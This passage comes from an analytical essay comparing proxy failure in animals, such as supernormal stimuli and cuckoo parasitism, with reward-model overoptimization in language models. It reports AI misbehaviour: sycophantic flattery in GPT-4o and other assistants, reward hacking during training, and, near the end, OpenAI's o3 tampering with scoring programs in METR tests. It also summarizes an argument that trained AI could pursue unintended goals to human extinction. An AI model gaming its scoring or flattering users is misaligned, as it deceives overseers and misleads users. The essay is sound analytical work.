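The medical rule may misjudge an unusual patient, but the symptoms of heart attacks do not change because doctors adopt it. The gull's preference for larger eggs is similar. It reliably separates eggs from pebbles, and it fails on a giant dummy even though no eggs evolved or learned to exploit it. If Burns is right, a theory that requires feedback on the proxy fits the reward model better than it fits the gull.

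### When pursuing a proxy must do harm

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, adopts the term "proxy failure" and examines when maximizing a fixed proxy leads to bad outcomes. It uses a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world is a list of features. The true goal depends on all of them, the proxy depends on only some, and limited resources force a tradeoff.

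In one of Neth's examples, the goal is the sum of two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Each additional unit of either uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty. Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, for a total of 6.

| Stage of optimization | x (the proxy) | y | Total (the goal) |
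|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Unused budget spent on x | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Some of y traded for x | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| All of y traded for x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The goal rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising, as in the overoptimization experiments. But this proxy contains no noise and is never applied to unfamiliar cases. One more unit of x is worth exactly as much at the end as at the beginning, so the harm comes entirely from what the proxy leaves out.

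Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a process ends at the highest proxy value the budget allows, every feature missing from the proxy must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimizer could lower one of those features slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes, and score higher.

That result does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. If the world in the example starts with 2 units of each feature, the total ends at 4.25, slightly better than the initial 4. Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that at least one omitted feature starts above its minimum and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, fully optimizing the proxy is certain to do harm. The condition seems reasonable wherever things are already in tolerable balance and the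 proxy misses something important. Neth prefers it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which implies harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough and excludes any goal whose value has a lower limit.

Rubric-based training fits this picture closely, because the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied gave little weight to errors and the trained model's answers became less accurate. A diet that maximized sweetness would similarly leave no room for protein or fibre, but people get full or tired of the taste long before they reach that maximum. Neth acknowledges that the results describe only the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

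*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) locates the turning point. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Optimizing a policy means moving it as far as possible in that direction.

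In a two-dimensional example, a walker in a fenced field gets proxy reward for going east, while the goal is to go north-east. Every 100 metres east is also 71 metres of progress north-east. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs mostly south and slightly east. Each 100 metres along it takes the walker 45 metres east, which still earns proxy reward, but also 89 metres south, for a net loss of 32 metres measured towards the north-east. The goal value therefore starts to fall at the fence, even though the proxy and goal directions have not changed.

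Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If the developer knows only that the true reward lies within some angle of the proxy, the true reward is certain not to fall as long as that angle and the angle between the proxy and the current direction of travel add up to no more than 90 degrees. With an uncertainty of 45 degrees, the walker may follow a fence that runs 30 degrees south of east, but should stop at the one in the example, which runs 63 degrees south of east. Because the rule guards against the worst case, it can stop a run that would have kept improving. In their simulations of several kinds of small artificial environment, true reward eventually fell in about a fifth of the runs, so an imperfect proxy often does no harm even when an algorithm optimizes it fully.

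In both models, harm starts when gains on the proxy begin to use up something the goal needs. Similar limits apply to animals. A bird can cover only so much with its body, and a beetle that spends the afternoon on a bottle loses time it could have spent with a female. These limits could make a misplaced preference harmful even if the animal's detector were only slightly biased.

### Four ways a proxy can part from its goal

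Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the animal and machine cases overlap in some of them but not all.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for large positive errors. If goal and error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, an item whose proxy value is 4 standard deviations of the goal above average has an expected goal value only 2 standard deviations above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. This variant is unavoidable wherever a measure is imperfect, but it is also the mildest, because the remedy is to expect less from the top scorers. With normal errors, harder selection still improves the goal, though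 *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can make the top scorers worse when the errors have heavy enough tails. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online response to the classification, objects that the original law was hardly about this variant, and that a definition broad enough to include it covers a great deal.

The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy proved reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to prediction outside the sample, and *Embedded Agency* compares it to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating. Examples include Tinbergen's giant egg, the striped rod, the solar panel, and answers far from the training data that a reward model wrongly scores highly. This is the variant that supernormal stimuli and overoptimization most clearly share. It has two forms. In one,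 the evaluator is a simplified rule that was good enough for ordinary cases, as "larger is better" was for a gull choosing between eggs and pebbles. In the other, the relationship between proxy and target changes past some point. Strong polarization was a reliable sign of water for mayflies while water was its only common source, and a better eye for polarization would not make it reliable again around solar panels.

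Causal Goodhart results from changing the proxy directly, or from changing something else that affects the proxy without affecting the goal in the same way. If teachers train general test-taking skills, two tests that used to agree because both reflected ability will agree less. If a male widowbird's tail length normally indicates his condition to females, the tails that Andersson lengthened with glue did not. Artificial sweeteners break the connection between sweetness and energy in the same way. For language models, Gao and colleagues imagine that informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model would then learn to reward length, and optimization would produce long answers that are no better. They expected this to look the same as regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

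In the adversarial variant, another party with its own aims exploits the proxy. Examples are the cuckoo chick that exploits a reed warbler and the male spider that offers a female an empty husk wrapped in silk. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this variant, because they judged the models they trained in 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers the category too broad to be very useful. John and colleagues nearly agree, since they regard the causal and adversarial variants as functionally equivalent, differing only in who or what does the optimizing.

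The variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, and sugar is an example of nearly all of them. Concentrated sweetness lies outside the ancestral range, refining separates it from the rest of the fruit, and companies profit from the result. The classification therefore cannot establish that two failures are the same. Supernormal stimuli and reward-model overoptimization do share the extremal mechanism, but the adversarial one is common in biology and appears in reward-model training only if the policy has aims of its own.

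### Whether the failure remains when nobody optimizes

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition sets a stricter test, since it requires that optimization cause the breakdown between proxy and goal. To apply it, we can imagine removing the process that searches for options that score high on the proxy and ask whether the failure remains. If it does, the cause is *distribution shift*, the machine-learning term for a difference between the cases that shaped a system and those it now encounters.

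John and colleagues make a similar distinction in their theory. An evaluator reflects only a finite set of past environments, while the possible future ones are endless, so even random change will tend to make the proxy diverge from the goal. Optimization also biases the search towards environments where they diverge. Neth likewise notes that events unrelated to optimization can push a proxy out of the region where it works, and that it may be hard to tell whether optimization or something else is responsible.

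The test removes any process that creates or promotes options because of the response they draw. It leaves in place the light, everyday selection for a high score that happens when a gull picks the larger of two dummies or a person chooses between two desserts.

| Case | Search to remove | Does the failure remain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy eggs | Experimenters' design of the dummies | Yes, for any similar object that turned up by accident | Distribution shift |
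| Beetles on bottles | None, since nobody designed bottles for beetles | Yes | Distribution shift |
| Sugar | Breeding, refining and recipes that raise sweetness to raise sales | In part | Both |
| Ranked feeds | Ranking by predicted reactions | In part | Both, with the ranking's share as Goodhart |
| Reward models | Best-of-n or reinforcement learning | No | Goodhart in the strict sense |
| Cuckoo begging | Selection for calls that bring more food | No | Goodhart in the strict sense |

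The beetles are the clearest case. Brewers chose brown glass and a dimpled surface for reasons that had nothing to do with insects, and male beetles mounted the bottles anyway. The dummy eggs are less clear, because experimenters put a giant egg beside an oystercatcher specifically to see how the bird would respond. But they didn't need a search to find the error. A single enlarged egg revealed it, and an equally large object that rolled there by accident would have drawn the same response.

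The evidence on sugar is mixed. Growers have long selected sugar cane for its sugar content, and companies have tuned recipes to the sweetness people like most. Without this, there would be much less concentrated sugar to eat. But British sugar consumption doubled soon after rationing ended, when the main change was that people could buy as much as they liked. Participants in Hall's first trial overate without finding the food more pleasant. Easy access and soft, energy-dense food can therefore cause overeating without raising the taste evaluator's output. Nobody can run an experiment to separate these causes for a whole society, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

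Researchers came closer to running the test on feeds. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, most of the anger in political posts remained in the chronological feed, and the algorithm added about ten percentage points. Even this comparison does not remove all the optimization, because people still write posts to get reactions, and the rankings influence what they write.

A reward model's errors do little damage before a policy is optimized against it. The errors are already there, as Fein and colleagues found when they tested reward models on fixed pairs of answers, but the starting policy seldom writes the answers that would expose the worst of them. The fall in Gao's curves appears only as the policy moves away from this starting point. The cuckoo is the closest biological counterpart. Reed warblers' response to begging calls serves their own broods well, but it becomes a liability because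 selection has shaped cuckoo chicks to exploit it.

It is largely true that the test depends on a stipulated definition and that the evaluator's error is the same in every row. A gull and a reward model both generalize from a limited set of cases, and both can overrate something outside it. The cases differ in how the evaluator comes to encounter the overrated thing. Under distribution shift, it appears for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's error, so its frequency depends on the environment, and a single change such as replacing the bottles can end the harm. Under Goodhart in the strict sense, the search finds new errors for as long as it continues, and correcting one may redirect it to another. Calling both Goodhart is reasonable if the label refers to the evaluator's error, but misleading if it implies that someone or something optimized against the gull.

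### Two ways to map people onto machine learning

People compare humans with trained AI systems in different ways. In one version, the innate reward system corresponds to the reward model and a person's habits correspond to the policy. Evolution shaped the reward system before the person was born, and during life the brain strengthens behaviour that brings reward. If candy is more rewarding than fruit, the person learns to choose candy. The fault is in the reward system, since the learning works properly.

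This has the same structure as overoptimization, although the fit is imperfect. A reward model stays fixed during training, while the reward from food changes with hunger and experience. People can also reflect on their habits and decide to override them.

In the other version, evolution corresponds to the training process, reproductive success to the training score, and the human being to the trained system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They argue that natural selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but the people it produced want sweet food, sex and company. People then invented sucralose and contraception, which satisfy those wants without serving the original criterion, and an observer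 who knew only that criterion could not have predicted these inventions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI training. A system trained to be helpful would acquire wants that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and would pursue them in unforeseen ways once it had the power to do so.

Whatever its merits, this argument describes what machine-learning researchers call *goal misgeneralization*, not overoptimization. The trained system's own aims diverge from the score, which can happen even with a perfect reward signal. In the evolutionary case, the score is reproductive success, which is also evolution's goal, as far as evolution can be said to have one, so the score and the goal cannot diverge. When people use contraception and have fewer children, both fall, whereas in Gao's experiments one rose while the other fell.

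Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had already disputed the analogy in response to an interview in which Yudkowsky presented it. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope argues that AI training should be compared to learning within a lifetime. Evolution selected genomes, which specify a brain's learning machinery and reward circuits, so its role resembles that of engineers who try out different architectures and reward functions. It did not adjust anyone's values directly. A person who has never eaten ice cream has no particular desire for it, and develops one only after eating some and having the brain's reward circuits respond. On this view, a liking for ice cream is what one would expect from the reward the person received, and it gives no reason to think that trained systems end up with aims unrelated to their training signal.

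Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that evolution is still an example of a powerful optimizer producing minds that do not share its criterion. The disagreement is about whether gradient-based training is more like evolution or like learning in a brain. Like learning in a brain, it adjusts a system's internal connections in response to the system's own behaviour, which supports Pope. But language model training starts from random weights, so it also has to build the learner, as evolution did for animals. Neither analogy covers both features, so neither can settle what goals an AI system would develop.

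Pope's reply also offers little reassurance about reward models. If trained systems come to pursue what their training rewarded, a reward model that rewards flattery will produce a system that flatters. On his argument, the problem lies in the score rather than the trained system, as it does in overoptimization.

### Whose goal fails when the goal is fitness

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition refers to a goal that the optimizer intends. Developers have such a goal and can recognize that a padded answer isn't what they wanted. Because a lineage of beetles has no intended goal, a biologist who speaks of failure has to supply one. Reproductive success is a natural choice for beetles and mayflies, and eggs that dry out on a road are a loss by any measure a biologist would use.

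For people, treating fitness as the goal would oddly make contraception one of the great human failures, while candy might not count as a failure at all. The psychiatrist George Ainslie points out in another commentary on John and colleagues' article that birth control can increase people's welfare while reducing their number of children. He argues that natural selection works too slowly to set the goals of anyone's life, so those goals must come from patterns of reward.

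John and colleagues use the term proxy appropriation for cases where a proxy's failure at one level serves a goal at another, as with artificial sweeteners. Aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar by weight, so it defeats the purpose of the sweet-taste receptor, which is to identify food that supplies energy. A dieter chooses it for exactly that reason, so the receptor's failure serves the person's goal. A snack company that exploits the same receptor to sell more food is also appropriating a proxy, but for the company's own goal.

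If neither fitness nor momentary reward will do as the goal, we need some other way to tell a bad habit from a preference. Ainslie argues that the brain rewards addictive behaviour in the same way as any other, but that addictive behaviour is distinguished by being preferred only temporarily. A smoker who wants a cigarette tonight but wishes every morning to have quit has a lasting goal that the nightly choice defeats. The quick choices of people rating language models can similarly conflict with their considered judgement. By that standard, someone who regrets the third hour of scrolling and a rater who prefers a confident answer until checking it have failed in much the same way. Judging either case like this doesn't require assuming that evolution has goals.

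Some economists would reject the standard. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that even addiction can be rational, and John and colleagues take them to mean that an addict's drug use by definition reflects the addict's preferences. That assumption rules out proxy failure in people. If we likewise defined quality as whatever raters quickly choose, a reward model could be wrong only by mispredicting those choices, and any padding or flattery that raters chose would count as an improvement.

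## Differences in speed and scale, and what they imply

The harm from these failures depends on how quickly a search finds the evaluator's errors and how quickly something corrects them. Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks both evolve over generations of similar length, so neither can gain much on the other within a lifetime. A new recipe can reach millions of people within months, while the taste receptors it exploits take many generations to change. When developers optimize a language model against a reward model, the search takes hours or days, and the correction takes as long as people need to notice a fault and train a better reward model.

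### How fast natural selection moves a trait

Biologists predict the response to selection with the breeder's equation, which in its simplest standardized form is

R = h² · β

Here R is the change in a trait's average per generation, in standard deviations of the trait. β is the selection gradient, which measures how steeply reproductive success rises with the trait. If β is 0.16, an animal one standard deviation above average in the trait has reproductive success 16 per cent above average. The heritability h² is the share of the variation between individuals that parents pass on to their young.

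*The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) compiles more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 field studies of 62 species. *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues, 2012) uses a larger collection and puts the median size of the selection gradient at about 0.16. We can take heritability to be 0.3, roughly the average Timothy Mousseau and Derek Roff found for behavioural traits in a 1987 survey.

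With these values, the average moves 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048 standard deviations per generation. If reward-model scores follow a normal distribution, picking the best of 1,000 answers raises the average score of the chosen answers by 3.24 standard deviations in one step. Natural selection at the median rate would take nearly 70 generations to produce a shift that large.

| Selection gradient | Shift per generation (standard deviations) | Generations for a shift of 3.24 | Years for a small bird (1.9 years per generation) | Years for people (28 years per generation) |
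|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (half the median) | 0.024 | 135 | 260 | 3,800 |
| 0.16 (median) | 0.048 | 68 | 130 | 1,900 |
| 0.50 (unusually strong) | 0.15 | 22 | 40 | 600 |

The difference has two sources. First, best-of-1,000 keeps only one candidate in a thousand, while natural selection usually gives some animals slightly more young than others, so selection is about 20 times as strong in best-of-1,000. Second, the developer delivers the chosen answer unchanged, whereas parents pass on only the heritable part of whatever made them successful. This accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3.

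The calculation assumes that the gradient and the heritability stay constant, that variation in the trait does not run out, and that selection on related traits does not oppose the change. For best-of-n, it covers only the proxy, so a rise of 3.24 standard deviations in reward-model score may bring a much smaller gain in quality, or a loss. Best-of-n also leaves the policy unchanged, so its gains do not accumulate from one prompt to the next as genetic change does over generations. Reinforcement learning is more like evolution because its changes to the policy do accumulate.

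The median row probably overstates how fast most wild animals evolve. The magnitude of a gradient cannot be negative, so random errors in small samples inflate its average, and Kingsolver and colleagues found in their 2012 analysis that correcting for this changed the estimates substantially. About 98 per cent of the estimates measured only one component of fitness, such as survival or mating success. Estimates can also be biased when good feeding makes an animal both larger and more fertile, because size then appears to bring success but the young do not inherit the good feeding. In *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population*, the gradient for body size in 1,185 female salmon was 0.23, above the median, yet the population's average size did not evolve as that figure would predict.

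Some estimates exceed 0.5, however, and short generations can make up for weak selection. The slow pace in the table applies to animals that take years to breed. Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept populations of the bacterium *E. coli* growing since 1988 at about 6.6 generations a day, so 70 generations take less than 11 days.

### Corrections that biologists have measured

The best-dated genetic change in people's response to a food is lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult, which most mammals lose after weaning. Richard Evershed and colleagues reported in 2022 that people in Europe were using milk by about 7000 BC. The gene variant responsible first appears in ancient European DNA from about 4700 BC and did not become common until about 1000 BC. Joachim Burger and colleagues (2020) found it in only about 7 per cent of gene copies among people killed in a battle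 in northern Germany around 1200 BC. They estimated that carriers have since had a selective advantage of about 6 per cent per generation.

One copy of the lactase persistence variant is enough to digest milk. With an advantage of 6 per cent, such a variant takes about 60 generations, or some 1,600 years, to rise from 7 to 50 per cent of gene copies. Rising from one copy in a thousand to 7 per cent takes longer, about 73 generations, because selection acts slowly when few people carry the variant. Lactase persistence changed what milk does in the gut and did not correct a misleading taste, so it is evidence about the speed of genetic change, not about how quickly people lose a harmful preference.

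Birds that cuckoos parasitize are a closer match, because a cuckoo's egg exploits the host's judgement of which eggs are its own. In *Dynamic relationships between the Common Cuckoo and a new host*, Nakamura (1998) reported that common cuckoos in central Japan had begun parasitizing a new host, the azure-winged magpie, about 30 years earlier, and had since come to parasitize 80 per cent of magpie nests in some regions. The magpies seldom defended themselves at first, but within a few decades they attacked cuckoos and threw out foreign eggs much more often.

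According to *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*, researchers have argued that this rise was too fast for genetic change, and that the magpies already had an unused ability to reject eggs. The same paper reports that azure-winged magpies rejected 90.3 per cent of foreign eggs at a site where no cuckoo had parasitized them. In *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China*, three Chinese populations also rejected eggs unlike their own at very high rates, although magpies near Wuhan accepted the eggs of another cuckoo, the Asian koel, which closely resemble their own. These results support the idea of an older ability. But when cuckoos lay in four nests in five, a bird that rejects their eggs has a large advantage, so genes for rejection could also have spread quickly if some magpies already carried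 them.

In southern Spain the correction was slower. Soler, Soler and colleagues (1994) found in *Micro-evolutionary change in host response to a brood parasite* that the rate at which magpies ejected great spotted cuckoo eggs rose by 0.5 per cent a year. If this means half a percentage point, a rise from 10 to 60 per cent would take a century.

Hosts can also drop a defence quickly. Michael Brooke, Nicholas Davies and David Noble tested reed warblers at an English fen in the mid-1980s and again in 1997. Cuckoos had become scarce at the fen by then, and the share of warblers that rejected unlike eggs had fallen from about 75 to 25 per cent. Twelve years is too short for a genetic change of that size in these birds, so individual warblers were probably adjusting their behaviour to the risk.

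To separate genetic change from such adjustments, biologists need a population that has lived without cuckoos for a long time. People created two such populations by taking the village weaver, an African songbird, to Mauritius in 1886 and to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than two centuries ago. In Africa, the diederik cuckoo lays eggs that resemble the weavers' own in weaver nests. Each female weaver lays eggs of a consistent colour and spotting, but these differ greatly between females, so a cuckoo's egg that matches one clutch stands out in another. *Evolution of bird eggs in the absence of cuckoo parasitism* (Lahti, 2005) found that both island populations had lost much of the consistency within clutches and much of the variation between females.

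The weavers' ability to recognize a foreign egg lasted much longer. Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, replaced one egg with a foreign one in 394 nests across the two islands, South Africa and The Gambia. Island birds rejected fewer foreign eggs, but their own eggs had changed in ways that made a randomly chosen foreign egg harder to distinguish. Lahti therefore compared each foreign egg with the most similar egg in the nest. He also brought eggs from South Africa to Mauritius and painted 71 eggs on Hispaniola, most in colours rare or absent there. For a given difference in appearance, island and African birds rejected eggs about equally often. He found no significant decline in the ability after roughly 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola.

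Selection hardly acts against a mechanism that does nothing when there are no cuckoos. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports the same pattern in another cuckoo host, a songbird that people introduced to Hawaii in the early twentieth century. The earlier research on Hispaniola also shows how easily biologists can misread the speed of correction. One team measured little rejection there between 1974 and 1982, and another measured a great deal in 1998 and inferred that the birds had regained a lost defence in 16 years. Lahti's result allows the simpler explanation that one team's foreign eggs differed more from the hosts' eggs than the other's did.

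*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* points out that rejecting eggs has a downside, so hosts do better to accept every egg when parasitism is rare enough. Suppose rejection saves three chicks in a parasitized nest but loses a fifth of a chick, on average, in an unparasitized one, because the bird sometimes throws out its own egg. Rejection then pays off only if cuckoos parasitize more than about 6 per cent of nests. Accepting cuckoo eggs may therefore be a sensible response to a small risk rather than a mistake that evolution has yet to correct.

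### How quickly developers train and repair

Developers rarely publish the length of their training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *Nature* in 2025 that reinforcement learning for its R1 model took about 80 hours on 512 graphics processors. A related model, R1-Zero, took about 198 hours. Most of this training rewarded answers that a program could check. DeepSeek added rewards from preference models only in the last 400 steps because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with the weaker judge also passed its peak within a few hundred steps.

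How long a repair takes depends on what developers are repairing. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after it started releasing it, and could act that quickly because it still had the previous version. But restoring an old policy does not fix the evaluator that rewarded flattery. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had shown that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Two years later, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did.

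Length bias has a similar history. OpenAI's researchers had noticed it by 2022, and four years later Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models overcorrected for it.

| Case | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lactase persistence in Europe | The gene variant went from first detection to common | About 3,700 years |
| Village weavers on Mauritius | Eggs became less distinctive, but recognition did not decline significantly | About 115 years (60 generations) |
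| Azure-winged magpies in Japan | Egg rejection went from rare to frequent | A few decades |
| Reed warblers in England | Rejection fell from about 75 to 25 per cent | About 12 years |
| DeepSeek's R1 | The full reinforcement learning stage | About 80 hours |
| GPT-4o in 2025 | OpenAI went from release to withdrawal | 4 days |
| Length bias in reward models | A known preference for long answers became, in some models, a preference for short ones | About 4 years |

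A company can therefore remove a faulty policy faster than any animal population can change, but changing a known bias in reward models has taken years. During those years, developers did many training runs, and in each one the policy could learn to exploit the bias again. The table is a rough guide because the cases differ in kind and companies publicize quick repairs more readily than faults they have not fixed.

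### One policy and many users

Individuals in a wild population respond differently to the same lure. In *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation*, magpies in southern Spain rejected 20 of 54 model cuckoo eggs. When magpies were tested over several years, some always accepted foreign eggs and others always rejected them. The birds that reject raise more young where cuckoos are common, and their offspring can inherit whatever made them reject. Without inherited differences, the heritability in the breeder's equation would be zero and the population could not respond to selection.

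Variation can also be a defence. The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African songbird, lays eggs in many colours, although each female always lays the same colour. The cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in prinia nests, can match only some of these colours. If all prinias laid identical eggs, a single successful imitation would work in every nest. Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens compared eggs collected at one site in Zambia over 40 years and found that the colours of both species' eggs had changed. Discover's *Dueling Birds Evolve New Egg Colors in Decades* calls evolution at this pace rare.

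A language model that serves millions of people is closer to that last case. The same weights produce every answer, so a habit instilled by training, such as padding or flattery, can appear in any conversation. Suppose that a lure has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of 1,000 animals, independently. About 100 will be fooled, and the number will nearly always fall between 80 and 120. Now suppose that 1,000 people rely on a single evaluator with the same 10 per cent chance of being wrong. There is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are misled, and otherwise none are. Sharing an evaluator therefore concentrates the harm in rarer, larger failures, but does not by itself increase the average number misled, which is 100 in both cases.

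The example exaggerates the contrast, because a policy samples its answers at random and adjusts to each user's instructions, and people differ in how much a flattering answer affects them. People can also switch to another company's model, but this helps less if the models share faults. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) reported that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is a particular concern for reward training, where one language model often judges another.

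Uniformity also makes faults easier to correct. Most users would never see a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000, but a company that handles 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 examples of it daily, and one repair would reach everyone. Each gull chick, by contrast, has to learn for itself to prefer real heads to cardboard ones. This advantage depends on somebody recognizing the fault. Many users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so its many sycophantic replies did not lead to a large number of complaints.

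### What developers can do that a species cannot

Speed lets a policy exploit a reward model before anyone has looked at the results, but it also makes experiments quick to run. Developers can save copies of the policy at regular intervals, measure the quality of each and release the best one. They can then change the reward model and retrain from the same starting point, whereas a population of beetles has no saved copies to return to. Lenski's group can revive bacteria it froze earlier and let them evolve again, but the bacteria don't benefit from the repeat.

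This advantage depends on how well developers can measure quality. If raters prefer the better of two versions of a policy only 52 per cent of the time, developers need about 4,900 judgements for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing each of ten saved copies with a reference would take about 49,000. Developers cannot rely on the training reward instead, because it usually keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

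Choosing among versions by their test scores is also a form of optimization. If a developer trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will overstate its quality by about 1.9 standard deviations of the measurement error on average. If the test shares a fault with the reward model, choosing the highest-scoring version also selects for that fault. Fresh judgements of the chosen version correct the overstated score but don't undo the selection for the shared fault.

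Some goals also take time to measure. Hall's participants needed two weeks on each diet before the difference in their weight was clear, and researchers studying the end of sugar rationing had to wait decades to see its effect on diabetes. If flattering answers slowly make users worse at settling arguments or checking facts, a study has to follow those users for weeks or months. A developer can produce a new policy in days but cannot speed up its effects on people. Researchers can plot exact curves in overoptimization experiments because the gold reward model scores outputs immediately.

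### Whether reward models keep pace with better policies

More data and larger reward models both delay the decline in quality, as Gao's experiments showed, but with diminishing returns. If the best achievable gain follows the square-root-log law of Aouad and colleagues, and 1 per cent of responses are relevant to each prompt, then 300,000 comparisons support a search of 8 nats. A search of 12 nats would take about 16 million comparisons and raise the achievable gain by only 22 per cent.

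In the theory, this limit applies to reward models of any size, but in practice a larger network may recognize good features in answers that no rater has compared. The theory also treats the comparisons as fixed in advance, and Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens if developers choose them during training. Comparing the policy's newest answers should help, but by Gao's analysis it reduces only the errors that grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, not the ordinary noise present from the first step.

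It is less clear whether better policies exploit errors faster. Policy size made little difference in Gao's or Mahmoud's experiments. Gao and colleagues' larger policy even moved a shorter distance in the same number of steps. They suggest that a larger policy may imitate good human answers more accurately from the start, without searching harder.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability in four simulated environments with faulty rewards. The more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the goal. In a traffic simulation, the goal was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with larger neural networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so that vehicles already on the motorway could keep moving fast. In some environments, the true reward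 dropped sharply past a certain level of ability. These agents were not language models, but the result shows that a trend among weaker agents may not predict what stronger ones do.

Stronger language models have since begun to exploit their tests deliberately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tampered with scoring or found a similar shortcut in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. It did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The difference is probably because o3 could see the scoring program in the research tasks. Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might break down with such systems. METR's evidence comes from scoring programs rather than learned reward models, so it does not show how far the curves would shift. But the evidence that reward models keep pace with better policies comes mainly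 from experiments with policies that could not attempt such strategies.

### Inferences that do not carry over from animals to machines

Developers can look for an error in a reward model and train against it, while cuckoo hosts must wait for useful mutations or depend on abilities they already have. The fact that many hosts have accepted cuckoo eggs for thousands of years is therefore no reason to expect a reward model's errors to last as long. Similarly, the weavers' lasting ability to recognize eggs doesn't show that a repair to a reward model will last. The weavers kept that ability because nothing selected against it, but retraining changes weights that also hold earlier corrections, so developers have to test whether those corrections survive.

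Living animals also give a biased picture of how dangerous a misfiring preference can be. Biologists cannot observe a population that a lure has already driven extinct, so the cases they study are mostly ones the animals survived. Books and reviews are biased in the other direction, because they collect the most striking failures and seldom mention exaggerated cues that animals ignored. The survival of gulls and the fate of the beetles on the bottles therefore do not indicate how often optimizing against a reward model will do serious harm.

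Effect sizes do not carry over either. The striped rod's advantage over an ordinary head varied widely between experiments, and it has no equivalent in a reward model's units. The modest average harm in the social media experiments does not limit how much harm a badly optimized policy could do, since those users could close the app, get tired of it, or turn to friends. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine could be harmed by a single bad answer.

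The selection-speed calculation has a similar limit. It shows that a search can move a score much further in one step than natural selection moves a trait in a generation, but it doesn't show how much quality suffers. That depends on how closely the evaluator's errors align with the movement, which developers can learn only by measuring the trained policy.
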